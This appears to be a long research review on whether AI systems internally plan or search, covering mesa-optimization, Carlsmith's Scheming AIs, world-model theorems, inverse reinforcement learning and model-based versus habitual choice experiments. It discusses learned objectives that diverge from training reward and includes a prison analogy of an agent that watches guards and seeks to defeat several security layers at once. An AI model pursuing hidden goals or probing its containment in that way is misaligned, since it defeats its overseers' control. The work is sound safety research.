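Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) propose a more demanding criterion in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching. The procedure that trains a neural network is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network also runs its own search, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

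The definition is meant to separate what training selected a system to do from what the system pursues. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to pursue doors or to pursue red things, and its behavior in those mazes is the same either way. If it chooses actions by searching with an internal objective, that objective determines where it goes when the doors are blue and other objects are red. An objective inferred from behavior is less informative because every system's behavior fits some objective, as Shah showed with the twitching creature. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the system actually use the objective.

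They give two reasons why training might produce such systems. The first is that search copes well with variety, and they illustrate this with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on finding a network that does x bits of optimization for itself whenever it acts, and divide the rest among ready-made rules for the N situations. The total optimization applied to each situation is then

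(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 bits and f(x) be 10x. With 5 kinds of situation, using all of P for ready-made rules provides 200 bits for each kind, while using it all for search provides 100. With 1,000 kinds, the rules provide 1 bit for each, while search still provides 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important is probably that no rule helps in more than one kind of situation. In chess, moving a piece out of danger is useful in many positions, so what a network learns from one position carries over to others. This makes a network of general rules more competitive than the formula suggests.

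Their second reason is compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a short program that solves any maze. If training favors short descriptions, it may find the general program even when the training data contains only one maze. But if training favors fast computation, it should instead produce a model that uses rules worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. The argument therefore depends on whether training favors short descriptions or fast computation, and they say this is less clear for realistic training methods.

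In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network that played chess well without an attached search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Such networks now exist, and only studies of their internals can show whether this guess was right. They were also cautious about the definition, explaining in a footnote that their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

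### A goal and a process that pursues it

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, written as part of research mentored by Hubinger, compares the two criteria using finite automata, which are simple machines that read symbols one at a time and move between a fixed number of states. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

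Every nondeterministic finite automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, but the equivalent is often far larger. Suppose the task is to accept strings of 0s and 1s whose twentieth symbol from the end is 1. A nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states, because it can "guess" which 1 is twentieth from the end and count from there. A deterministic automaton has to track the last 20 symbols, which takes 2^20 states, or about a million.

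The post calls a machine behaviorally nondeterministic if its inputs and outputs are easier to describe that way, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. The million-state machine is nondeterministic only in the first sense. By analogy, a network that reproduces a planner's choices through a learned mapping could be a planner behaviorally but not mechanistically. The analogy is less helpful for deciding real cases, because nobody has a definition of planning as exact as that of nondeterminism, or can check for planning by reading a network's weights the way computer scientists can check for nondeterminism by reading a machine's list of transitions.

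According to the post, a system is mechanistically goal-directed if an investigator can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. The goal should be a fairly compact part of the mechanism, and the process should work in a broad range of environments. Describing the system this way should also help the investigator predict its internal structure. This last requirement resembles the intentional stance, which is used to predict behavior instead.

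The account deliberately leaves out far-sightedness, which appears in the behavioral list it adapts. The post argues that a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one might differ internally only in one number, the rate at which they discount later rewards. This omission makes sense for goal-directedness, but planning requires some attention to later outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer has the same gap, since it includes systems that search only among immediate outputs. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that the ability to plan over long periods adds most to the risk of bad results, so finding some kind of optimization inside a model is not enough.

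### Three strengths of mechanistic criterion

These accounts combine requirements that are better kept apart.

The weakest requirement is that the system has a world model that affects what it does. Meeting this requirement is not enough to satisfy the mechanistic criterion, because a language model might use what it knows about the effects of actions only to predict the next sentence of a story.

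One possible requirement is that the system represents a plan and that this representation causes its actions. The system need not have considered an alternative plan, but it must have formed the plan in response to its situation. Otherwise a washing machine would qualify, because its stored program represents the coming rinse and spin and causes both, even though the machine didn't form that program.

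The explicit search criterion requires a system to compare alternatives before it acts. Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to represent its objective explicitly.

| System | Uses a world model | Represented plan causes action | Searches over alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's lookup machine | No | No | No |
| Washing machine on a fixed cycle | No | Yes, but it did not make the plan | No |
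| Chess player who sees a checkmate in two and considers nothing else | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searchless chess program that scores each legal move | Debatable | None built in | One move deep |
| AlphaZero with its tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The requirements can't simply be ranked from weakest to strictest, because the searchless program compares alternatives without any built-in plan for later moves, while the chess player has a plan but compares nothing. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning sounds like search, but his "close enough" standard could include the chess player. Most people would say she planned her checkmate, so a criterion that excludes her is probably too strict. Requiring the system to form a plan using its world model, whether or not it compares that plan with others, seems closer to the ordinary meaning of planning.

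### Do people search?

The strict version fits ordinary human action poorly. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that humans are supposed to be the prime example of mesa-optimizers but don't fit the definition. People making a decision usually consider three or four alternatives at most, so the habits that bring those alternatives to mind do most of the selecting. There is also little reason to believe that the brain compares the alternatives against an explicit objective.

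One commenter replied that people do sometimes optimize explicitly, for instance when they try to get out of debt. The commenter imagined an architect designing a prison for three people. Alice thinks about escape all the time. Carol never does, although she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour watching the guards and planning escapes. If the prison has five layers of security and each works 90% of the time, Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside, because all five would have to fail by chance at once. Alice and Bob will look for a way to make them fail together, so the architect needs to treat Bob like Alice.

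This answers part of the objection. A mechanistic criterion can require that a system choose by search or from a represented plan at least sometimes, rather than always. An investigator who examines the system's internals during an hour of ordinary operation may therefore find neither, even if the system meets the criterion.

The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to defend. When another commenter asked whether an objective encoded in the brain's connections would count, the post's writer answered that "explicit" means easy to extract. But how easy an objective is to extract depends partly on the available tools. A network could then become an optimizer without changing, just because interpretability methods improved, which is odd for a criterion meant to describe the network's own structure.

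The post also describes a small network trained to collect keys and open chests. The network follows a wall until a key is in sight and then moves toward it. From outside, it seems to search for ways to get more keys, but the only selection it makes is to pick the highest of its final outputs. The post argues that the network could still pursue keys when its designers want something else, so a definition that excludes it misses some failures. That argument bears on which systems people should worry about, but it doesn't show that the network plans. In the discussion, one of the 2019 paper's writers was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and thought the claim worth keeping was that a system's goals can differ from the reward used to train it.

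### Search compiled into rules, and search built from simple steps

A programmer can also do the search in advance. For a small enough game, she can work backward from every final position, calculate the value of every earlier one and store the best moves. A program that uses this table plays perfectly without searching during a game. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, uses a similar possibility against Block. If scientists ever wrote a program that modeled a human mind, an automatic process could in principle transform it, step by step, into an enormous table with the same responses, without any programmer having to think of the replies in advance. McDermott argues that the table would just be an "optimized" version of the original program, and that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original.

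This weakens Block's comparison with Jones, since the table no longer echoes the thoughts of its programmers, but it is less persuasive as an argument about planning. A system plans at a particular time, and the moves in the game table were compared before the game started. This difference has practical effects whenever a compiled system covers only some of the possible situations, as in the earlier example of a game in which knights move differently. Block stipulates that his table covers everything, so the mechanistic distinction makes no difference to that machine's behavior within the hour.

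Most real systems combine search at the time they act with what they learned earlier. AlphaZero's network learns in training to predict which moves its search will favor, so the network that guides each new search already reflects some of the results of past searches. It is therefore often more useful to ask how much a system works out when it acts than whether it searches at all.

Search is also hard to recognize at a low level of description. Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* that all computation consists of smaller steps that don't themselves seem goal-directed. Even AlphaZero's search consists of operations such as adding one to a count or finding the larger of two numbers. Finding only simple operations in a network therefore doesn't rule out search, but a good result isn't enough to establish it. An investigator needs to identify states that stand for particular candidates and others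 that hold their evaluations. If she then lowers the evaluation of the leading candidate, the system should switch to another. Activation patching can test this, provided that she has found the right states.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In the same report, Carlsmith questions whether an AI system's goal will be a separate part that anyone could find. In what he calls clean goal-directedness, the system has a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its world model and its ability to reason about means and ends. Training could change the contents of the slot without changing the engine. In messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations activate, so it is hard to separate the system's goals from its beliefs and abilities.

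Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear on the distinction, but he links it to how easily goal pursuit breaks down. Some systems seem to pursue a goal only because they follow brittle rules, which stop serving it when circumstances change a little. He calls such systems "sphex-ish", after a wasp that philosophers often use as an example of rigid behavior. He thinks humans are somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task and often do it decently on the first try, but may also grab a cookie while walking past the jar without having decided to. Experience can also make rules of thumb better than explicit reasoning. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in a different market.

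Goals and abilities can also affect each other. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other cares deeply about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. The second will probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because compassion affects both what he wants and how well he can handle the animals.

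Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicit objective, which makes it harder to apply to a system with messy preferences than a criterion that requires only a represented plan. Someone choosing an apartment can list several, imagine living in each and pick one, even if her preferences are too jumbled to write down. She has searched and made a plan, but an investigator might not find a separate goal in her brain. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related doubt about goal probes, citing mice whose brains track progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself.

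Carlsmith expects AI systems around or even somewhat above human level to remain messy to some extent. He also thinks that pressure to adapt to many environments favors explicit reasoning about means and ends, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favors local rules. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes a similar conjecture, that an agent that is goal-directed in its behavior will also be goal-directed in its mechanism if its goals are complicated enough and its environments diverse enough. If this is true, the behavioral and mechanistic criteria will tend to agree about the most capable agents. The post offers no proof, and it leaves open how much "cached optimization" heuristics can hold and whether a large enough collection of them could reliably achieve complicated goals.

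## What theorems say about the insides of a competent agent

Some theorems show that an agent with certain abilities must contain a world model, but they don't show that it must search. Conant and Ashby published an early attempt, the good regulator theorem, in 1970. It shows little about what a controller has learned, because a controller that takes the same action in every state can satisfy it. This is weaker than how people often read the theorem, which is that any good controller of a system must contain a model of that system.

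Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of its environment if the agent comes close to the best possible result after every change in a large set of changes to that environment. The agent is told what changed but isn't retrained. The model becomes exact as the agent becomes optimal. For example, a doctor may move to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses, so it leaves out agents whose first action changes what they can do next, which is the usual situation in planning.

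### Competence at many goals requires a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address that situation in *General agents contain world models*. They model the environment as a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability P of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other.

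A simple goal is to reach a given state, or take a given action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can follow one another in a set order, and an agent meets a composite goal by completing any one of a set of such sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have the goal of either completing every step of a repair or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

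The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. The theorem assumes that, for every composite goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. So δ limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best. With δ = 0.5, the agent must succeed at least 30% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 60% of the time.

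An investigator who can find out what the agent would do for different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability. The error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and δ is 0.5. Competence at goals up to depth 21 guarantees an error of at most 0.20, and competence up to depth 2,001 lowers that limit to 0.02. Even if δ is 0.9, competence up to depth 2,001 guarantees an error below 0.05. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001 and δ is 0.5, the bound at depth 2,001 is 0.0014, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still stay within the bound.

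### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

The proof uses an algorithm that offers the agent two incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. Its composite goal is either to switch on a green light and then get through the door at most k times in ten pushes, or to switch on a red light and then get through more than k times. It has to return to the door after each push but has no time limit. Since the robot can't influence how often the door opens, its chance of success depends on which light it chooses.

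The investigator starts at k = 0 and raises k until the robot chooses green.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Red |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Red |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Red |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Green |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Green |

With ten pushes, a perfect robot first chooses green at k = 3, so the algorithm's estimate is (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, it switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. A robot with δ = 0.5 may switch as early as k = 2, because 38.3% is more than half of 61.7%, or as late as k = 4, so the estimate from ten pushes can be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. The investigator repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. She needs to know only the robot's first action each time, so she doesn't have to watch it push the door.

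Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. With the deepest goals, the average error was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.031 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The estimates were this good even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But they had designed these agents to learn a world model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, not whether an agent designed without a model acquires one.

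### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, but a list of the right choices would determine them too. In the door example, this list is a ten-entry table, with red for k from 0 to 2 and green for k from 3 to 9. Anyone who knows the rules of the test can work out from the table that the door opens about 30% of the time. No part of the table is a model of the door, and a robot that used it would look up an entry without comparing any alternatives.

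Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or for any other particular purpose. Their conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents is true of the information an agent must acquire, but it doesn't rule out an agent that acts on stored values or habits, provided that its choices are good enough.

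The goals in the proof also require less planning than their depth suggests. Once the robot has chosen a light, it only has to keep returning to the door and pushing it, with no time limit. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that moving at random is enough for this. The robot still has to judge which result is more likely.

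Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimizes only the next step, no limits on the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices, even if those choices are perfect. A robot that aims to be in the next room one step from now needs to know only which action is most likely to get it there. It will push the door if pushing works 30% of the time and kicking 20%, and also if pushing works 90% of the time and kicking 10%. If both work equally often, either choice is optimal, however likely they are to work.

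### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents δ must be below ½, because at δ = ½ a robot could toss a coin to choose the light and still meet the standard. The bound is also looser. With 1,000 pushes, a true probability of 0.3 and δ = 0.2, it is 0.022, compared with 0.016 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

He also strengthens the theorem by showing that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. Each of these goals offers a choice between two sequences, such as getting through the door on one push or failing on several pushes in a row. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.7³, or 34%, and the chance of four is 24%. A perfect robot therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. From these two choices alone, the investigator can infer that the door opens between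 28% and 32% of the time.

The theorem extends to partly hidden environments, even those where every state looks the same to the agent, but only because the goals still refer to the true states. The robot could succeed without ever detecting that it had got through the door. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need information about the transition probabilities, and the investigator couldn't recover them. Cifuentes adds that penalizing slow agents might make the result false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

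*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead uses bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. The agent needs to do well only on average across the bets. Simple bets don't reveal the agent's probabilities, because an agent that gives an event a 70% chance makes the same bet as one that gives it 90%. The investigator can tell these two agents apart by letting them choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. The first agent should choose the lottery, and the second should choose the bet.

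Nayebi also proves that doing well at such bets can require memory. Suppose a robot sees the same closed door after two different histories. In one, someone has oiled the hinges, and the door will open 90% of the time. In the other, someone has jammed it, and it will open only 10% of the time. If both histories are equally common, a robot that doesn't distinguish them will win half its bets on average, when it could win 90%. To do better, it has to remember something about what happened earlier, though the proof requires it to remember only what affects the bets.

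### Many rewards fit the same behavior

These proofs assume that the investigator sets the agent's goal and therefore knows it. In inverse reinforcement learning, she knows the environment and the agent's behavior, and tries to infer the reward the agent is maximizing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. More than one reward can fit the same behavior, and not all of the alternatives are trivial like that of Shah's twitching creature.

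Suppose a robot can move from room A to room B, and from B to room C, where its charger is and the task ends. It gets 10 points for reaching C and loses 1 point per move. A second reward function keeps these rewards but also adds 4 points whenever the robot enters B and subtracts 4 whenever it leaves.

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 3 |
| B to A | −1 | −5 |
| B to C | 9 | 5 |
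| Total for A to B to C | 8 | 8 |

The extra points always cancel by the time the robot reaches C, so the same route is best under both functions. An observer who inferred the second function might think the robot values being in B. This kind of change is called potential shaping, and it always preserves the set of optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result to all changes that leave a given task's optimal policies the same.

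The ambiguity remains when agents are imperfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers, among others, agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. If two reward functions lead to the same policy of this kind, no amount of data on the policy can distinguish them. The paper adds that this often doesn't matter. For example, any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one can be used to compute an optimal policy.

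The ambiguity does matter if two rewards fit the same behavior in one environment but lead to different behavior in another. If C is also the warmest room, the robot may be going there for the warmth. To check, an experimenter can move the charger to A and see where the robot goes. Richens and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh for the finding that an observer must know the optimal policy in several environments to fully determine the reward. Even then, the observer can't detect differences that don't affect what is optimal in any environment, such as the extra points for room B. The method also assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward throughout, so a robot that kept going to C out of habit would mislead the experimenter.

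An investigator who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs faces both problems at once. A robot that chooses green at k = 2 may underestimate how often the door opens, or it may prefer green lights.

### Which mechanistic requirement competence can establish

Competent behavior can establish at most the weakest of the three mechanistic requirements, that the agent has a world model that affects what it does. Under the theorem's assumptions, the policy must contain information about the consequences of actions, and the agent's choices must reflect that information. This may involve very little, as the ten-entry table shows.

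A lookup table is much less plausible for an agent that is competent at every goal up to a large depth. Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table would be too large to build, an objection also made to Block's lookup machine. Such an agent must compute its choices, probably in part from something like transition probabilities.

The theorems don't show that an agent searches. They also don't show that it represents a plan, since the goals in the proof require none beyond the first choice. Failing to recover a model doesn't rule out search either. An agent that compares all its actions by their immediate results is searching one step deep, yet its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. An agent may also plan badly with an accurate model, in which case Richens and colleagues say their algorithm could miss knowledge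 that a probe might find.

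## Behavioral experiments that separate planning from habit

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects food, or only because pressing was rewarded before. As long as nothing changes, both explanations predict the same presses. Psychologists tell them apart by changing the value of the food, or what pressing does, and watching whether the rat adjusts before it could form a new habit.

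Researchers call the two ways of choosing model-based and model-free control. A model-based system chooses actions by their predicted consequences, while a model-free system uses stored values or habits learned from past reward. A stored value records how well an action has tended to turn out, but not what the action leads to.

### Latent learning, devaluation and contingency degradation

In an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, one group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day, while another found none for the first ten days. Once the second group began finding food, they needed only a day or two to make as few errors as the first group. They had apparently learned the layout while wandering without a reward, which psychologists call latent learning. A model-free learner would have learned little of use during those ten days, because no route had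 led to a reward.

Outcome devaluation changes how much an animal wants something it has already learned to get. The experiment has three stages:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes that food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after a meal.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

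If the rat now presses less than a rat whose food has kept its value, it is probably using a link between pressing and that food. If it presses as much as before, psychologists call the pressing a habit. The lever has to deliver nothing in the last stage, because a rat that kept receiving the unwanted food could learn from each delivery to stop, and then even a habit would fade. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981 that rats pressed less for a food that had made them ill. Adams later found that rats with much longer training went on pressing. Long training doesn't reliably have this effect on people. A team led by Sanne de Wit tried five times to produce habits in healthy volunteers and failed each time, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recount in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*

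Contingency degradation leaves the food unchanged but weakens its connection to pressing the lever. After training, food arrives just as often whether or not the rat presses. A rat that keeps track of what pressing achieves should press less, while a rat pressing out of habit should continue. This test is harder to interpret than devaluation because the rat experiences the new arrangement during the test. A learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting could gradually learn that waiting yields as much food, without predicting anything.

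### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task for people that works like a small devaluation test on every trial. The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning. The 70/30 split never changes. Players knew this, and knew that each first symbol favored one screen, but had to learn which.

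Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins money there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A ended in a reward. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the blue screen and works out how best to get back there. If the blue screen is now worth 0.6 and the pink one is still worth 0.5, the two choices are worth

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
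B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

so the model-based learner switches to B.

| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
| Usual screen, no reward | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rare screen, reward | More likely | Less likely |
| Rare screen, no reward | Less likely | More likely |

Seventeen adults each played 201 trials. On average, a reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a model-free learner. But the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to a common or a rare transition, as it would for a model-based learner. Both effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. Daw and colleagues then fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, and the median weight on the model-based strategy was 39%. People differed a good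 deal, and only 10 of the 17 individually showed the model-based effect.

The players also tended to stick with the same first symbol regardless of what had happened on the previous trial. Psychologists have often treated habits and model-free control as the same thing, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reviews some recent accounts that instead link habits to how often someone has repeated an action. On those accounts, the habit would be the tendency to repeat, not the response to reward.

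A low model-based weight doesn't show that someone can't plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports that planning earns no more money than model-free learning on the original task, so players have little reason to make the effort. A high weight is also ambiguous. Daw and colleagues suggest that a model-free system could memorize a model-based system's recommendations and later carry them out without further planning. This would be amortized planning within one brain.

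### Storing predictions in advance

A learner can pass several of these tests by storing where its actions usually lead in the long run. It keeps a table M, called a successor representation, in which M(s, s′) is the number of times it expects to visit state s′ after starting in state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward in state s′ and the sum runs over all states. As Russek and colleagues (2017) show in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, choices that seem model-based can come from the kind of learning that model-free systems use, if it works on this table. The learner never has to step through a sequence of future states when it chooses.

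Suppose start 1 leads through a middle state to end X, worth 10 points, and start 2 leads through another middle state to end Y, worth 1 point. Once the learner knows both routes, the experimenter makes one of two changes and lets it travel only from the middle states onward. In reward revaluation, X and Y swap rewards. The table still correctly links start 1 to X, so the formula now gives start 1 a value of 1 and start 2 a value of 10, and the learner switches its preference to start 2. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay in place but the two middle states swap ends. The table still links start 1 to X, although start 1 now leads to Y, so the learner still prefers start 1 when start 2 is the better choice.

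| Learner | What it stores | After rewards change | After transitions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A value for each start | Wrong | Wrong |
| Successor representation | Where each start leads in the long run, and each state's reward | Right | Wrong |
| Model-based | Each single step, and each state's reward | Right | Right |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally treated responses to changes in rewards and to changes in transitions as tests of model-based learning. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used both changes to test whether people rely on stored long-run predictions, called the successor representation. Its 58 participants changed their preferences in both cases, but after a change in transitions they adjusted their preferences less and took longer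 to answer. A mixture of the successor representation and model-based calculation fitted these results, but neither fitted them alone.

Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether people simply learn about transitions more slowly than about rewards. Participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large new reward changed which choice was best in a middle room. People adjusted about as poorly as they did to a change in transitions, even though only the rewards had changed. A successor representation predicts this, because its table still reflects the choice the learner used to make in that room.

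Standard devaluation and latent learning experiments and the original two-step task change rewards but not the layout, so a successor representation is enough to pass them. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way. An animal that passes must have some information about what follows from its actions, which is a kind of world model, but it need not have compared possible futures when it chose.

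### Habits that depend on where the reward was

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed in simulations that model-free strategies can also look model-based in some versions of the two-step task. For example, a player could choose A when the pink screen has recently given rewards and B when the blue screen has. After choosing A and winning on the blue screen, this player switches to B, as a planner would, but without having worked out that B usually leads to blue. The player's two rules are habits that depend on where the last rewards came from, and long practice could produce them through reward alone.

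An experiment can block this strategy by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A sometimes becomes the better route to the blue screen. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that did this. A player who follows the two rules will then often choose the wrong symbol, while a model-based learner can learn the new transitions and work out the right one. But because there are only two arrangements, a learner with enough practice might acquire a separate pair of rules for each.

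### A network trained without a model

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a small recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next, on a two-step task with 80/20 transitions. At each step the network received the current screen, its previous action and its previous reward. Model-free training strengthened actions that turned out better than expected. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new rounds, so it could store anything it learned during a round only in its activations.

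The network followed the model-based pattern, switching its choice after a reward that came by a rare transition. In one trained network, the reward prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one. An analysis of how the last five trials influenced each choice was evidence against a simpler model-free explanation. Wang and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex might come to do model-based learning through model-free training. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier account of the work, stressed that a network can learn a procedure very different from the one that trained it.

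But the learned procedure may not be planning. In this version of the task, one screen is likely to give a reward whenever the other isn't, so the player only needs to know which screen is currently better. Researchers call this a latent state because the player has to infer it from the rewards. Suppose the better screen rewards the player 80% of the time and the other 20%. Starting from even odds, one reward on the blue screen raises the probability that blue is better to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A network could update this belief in its activations and use a fixed rule, stored in its weights, to choose a symbol based on that belief.

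Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks and compared them with several strategies. Model-based and latent-state strategies both fitted the networks' behavior well overall. Trial by trial, though, the networks' choice probabilities matched the latent-state strategy but not the model-based one, and more training brought the networks' activity closer to the latent-state form. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reported a similar result on simpler tasks, where the information a network carried from one episode to the next amounted to a belief about which task it was in. Wang and colleagues ran a related experiment on a task in which the rewarded side switched occasionally, and found that the network's activations grouped by which side was currently rewarded.

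Wang and colleagues' network is therefore probably a false positive for planning. It learned far more than a tendency to repeat rewarded actions, and treating it as a planner predicts its choices well, so it meets the behavioral criterion on this task. But it could have produced these results without predicting where A and B lead when it chooses, and the networks most like it seem to have used a rule instead. This conclusion is tentative because Ji-An and Mattar trained their own networks and reported the comparison in a conference abstract. Networks that play better when given extra thinking time, which a later section discusses, would be stronger evidence that model-free training can produce a planner.

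### Two-step tasks and language models

A language model playing the two-step task in a conversation is much like that network. Its weights don't change, and it adapts only through its activations and the text in front of it. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, playing a choice task described in text, showed signs of using a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. As before, GPT-3 may have produced these signs by planning, inferring a latent state or using stored predictions.

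A language model might also have read papers on the two-step task, which explain what a model-based player does after a rare transition, and could reproduce that pattern from memory. Changing the story from spaceships to something else would make the task harder to recognize, but the published pattern of choices would still apply. An experimenter could change the transition probabilities so that it doesn't. Suppose A leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and B leads there 90% of the time. If the player chooses A and wins on the pink screen, a planner should become more inclined to choose B, because B leads there more often. A player relying on habit would repeat A, and so would one following the published pattern, in which people repeat a choice after a common transition and a reward.

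Some recent work with language models and two-step data addresses a different question, how well a model predicts what people do. In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they had trained further on human choices from Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments that includes the two-step task. They reported that Centaur predicted people's choices better than several baseline models, even when they changed the task's presentation, and that its internal representations had become more like human brain activity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes what both findings show.

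*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports similar tests with smaller models. On three sets of two-step data, their average prediction errors were roughly 0.48 to 0.55 nats per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. This means the models gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 60%. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about whether the models themselves plan, because a model has to output a switch when predicting a player who switches after rare rewards, and a repeated choice when predicting a habitual player.

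Other studies examine how language models behave as agents, and here something like habit does appear. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, irrelevant objects influenced the agent, including a useless key, perhaps because keys usually help players progress in games.

### What a full devaluation test would need

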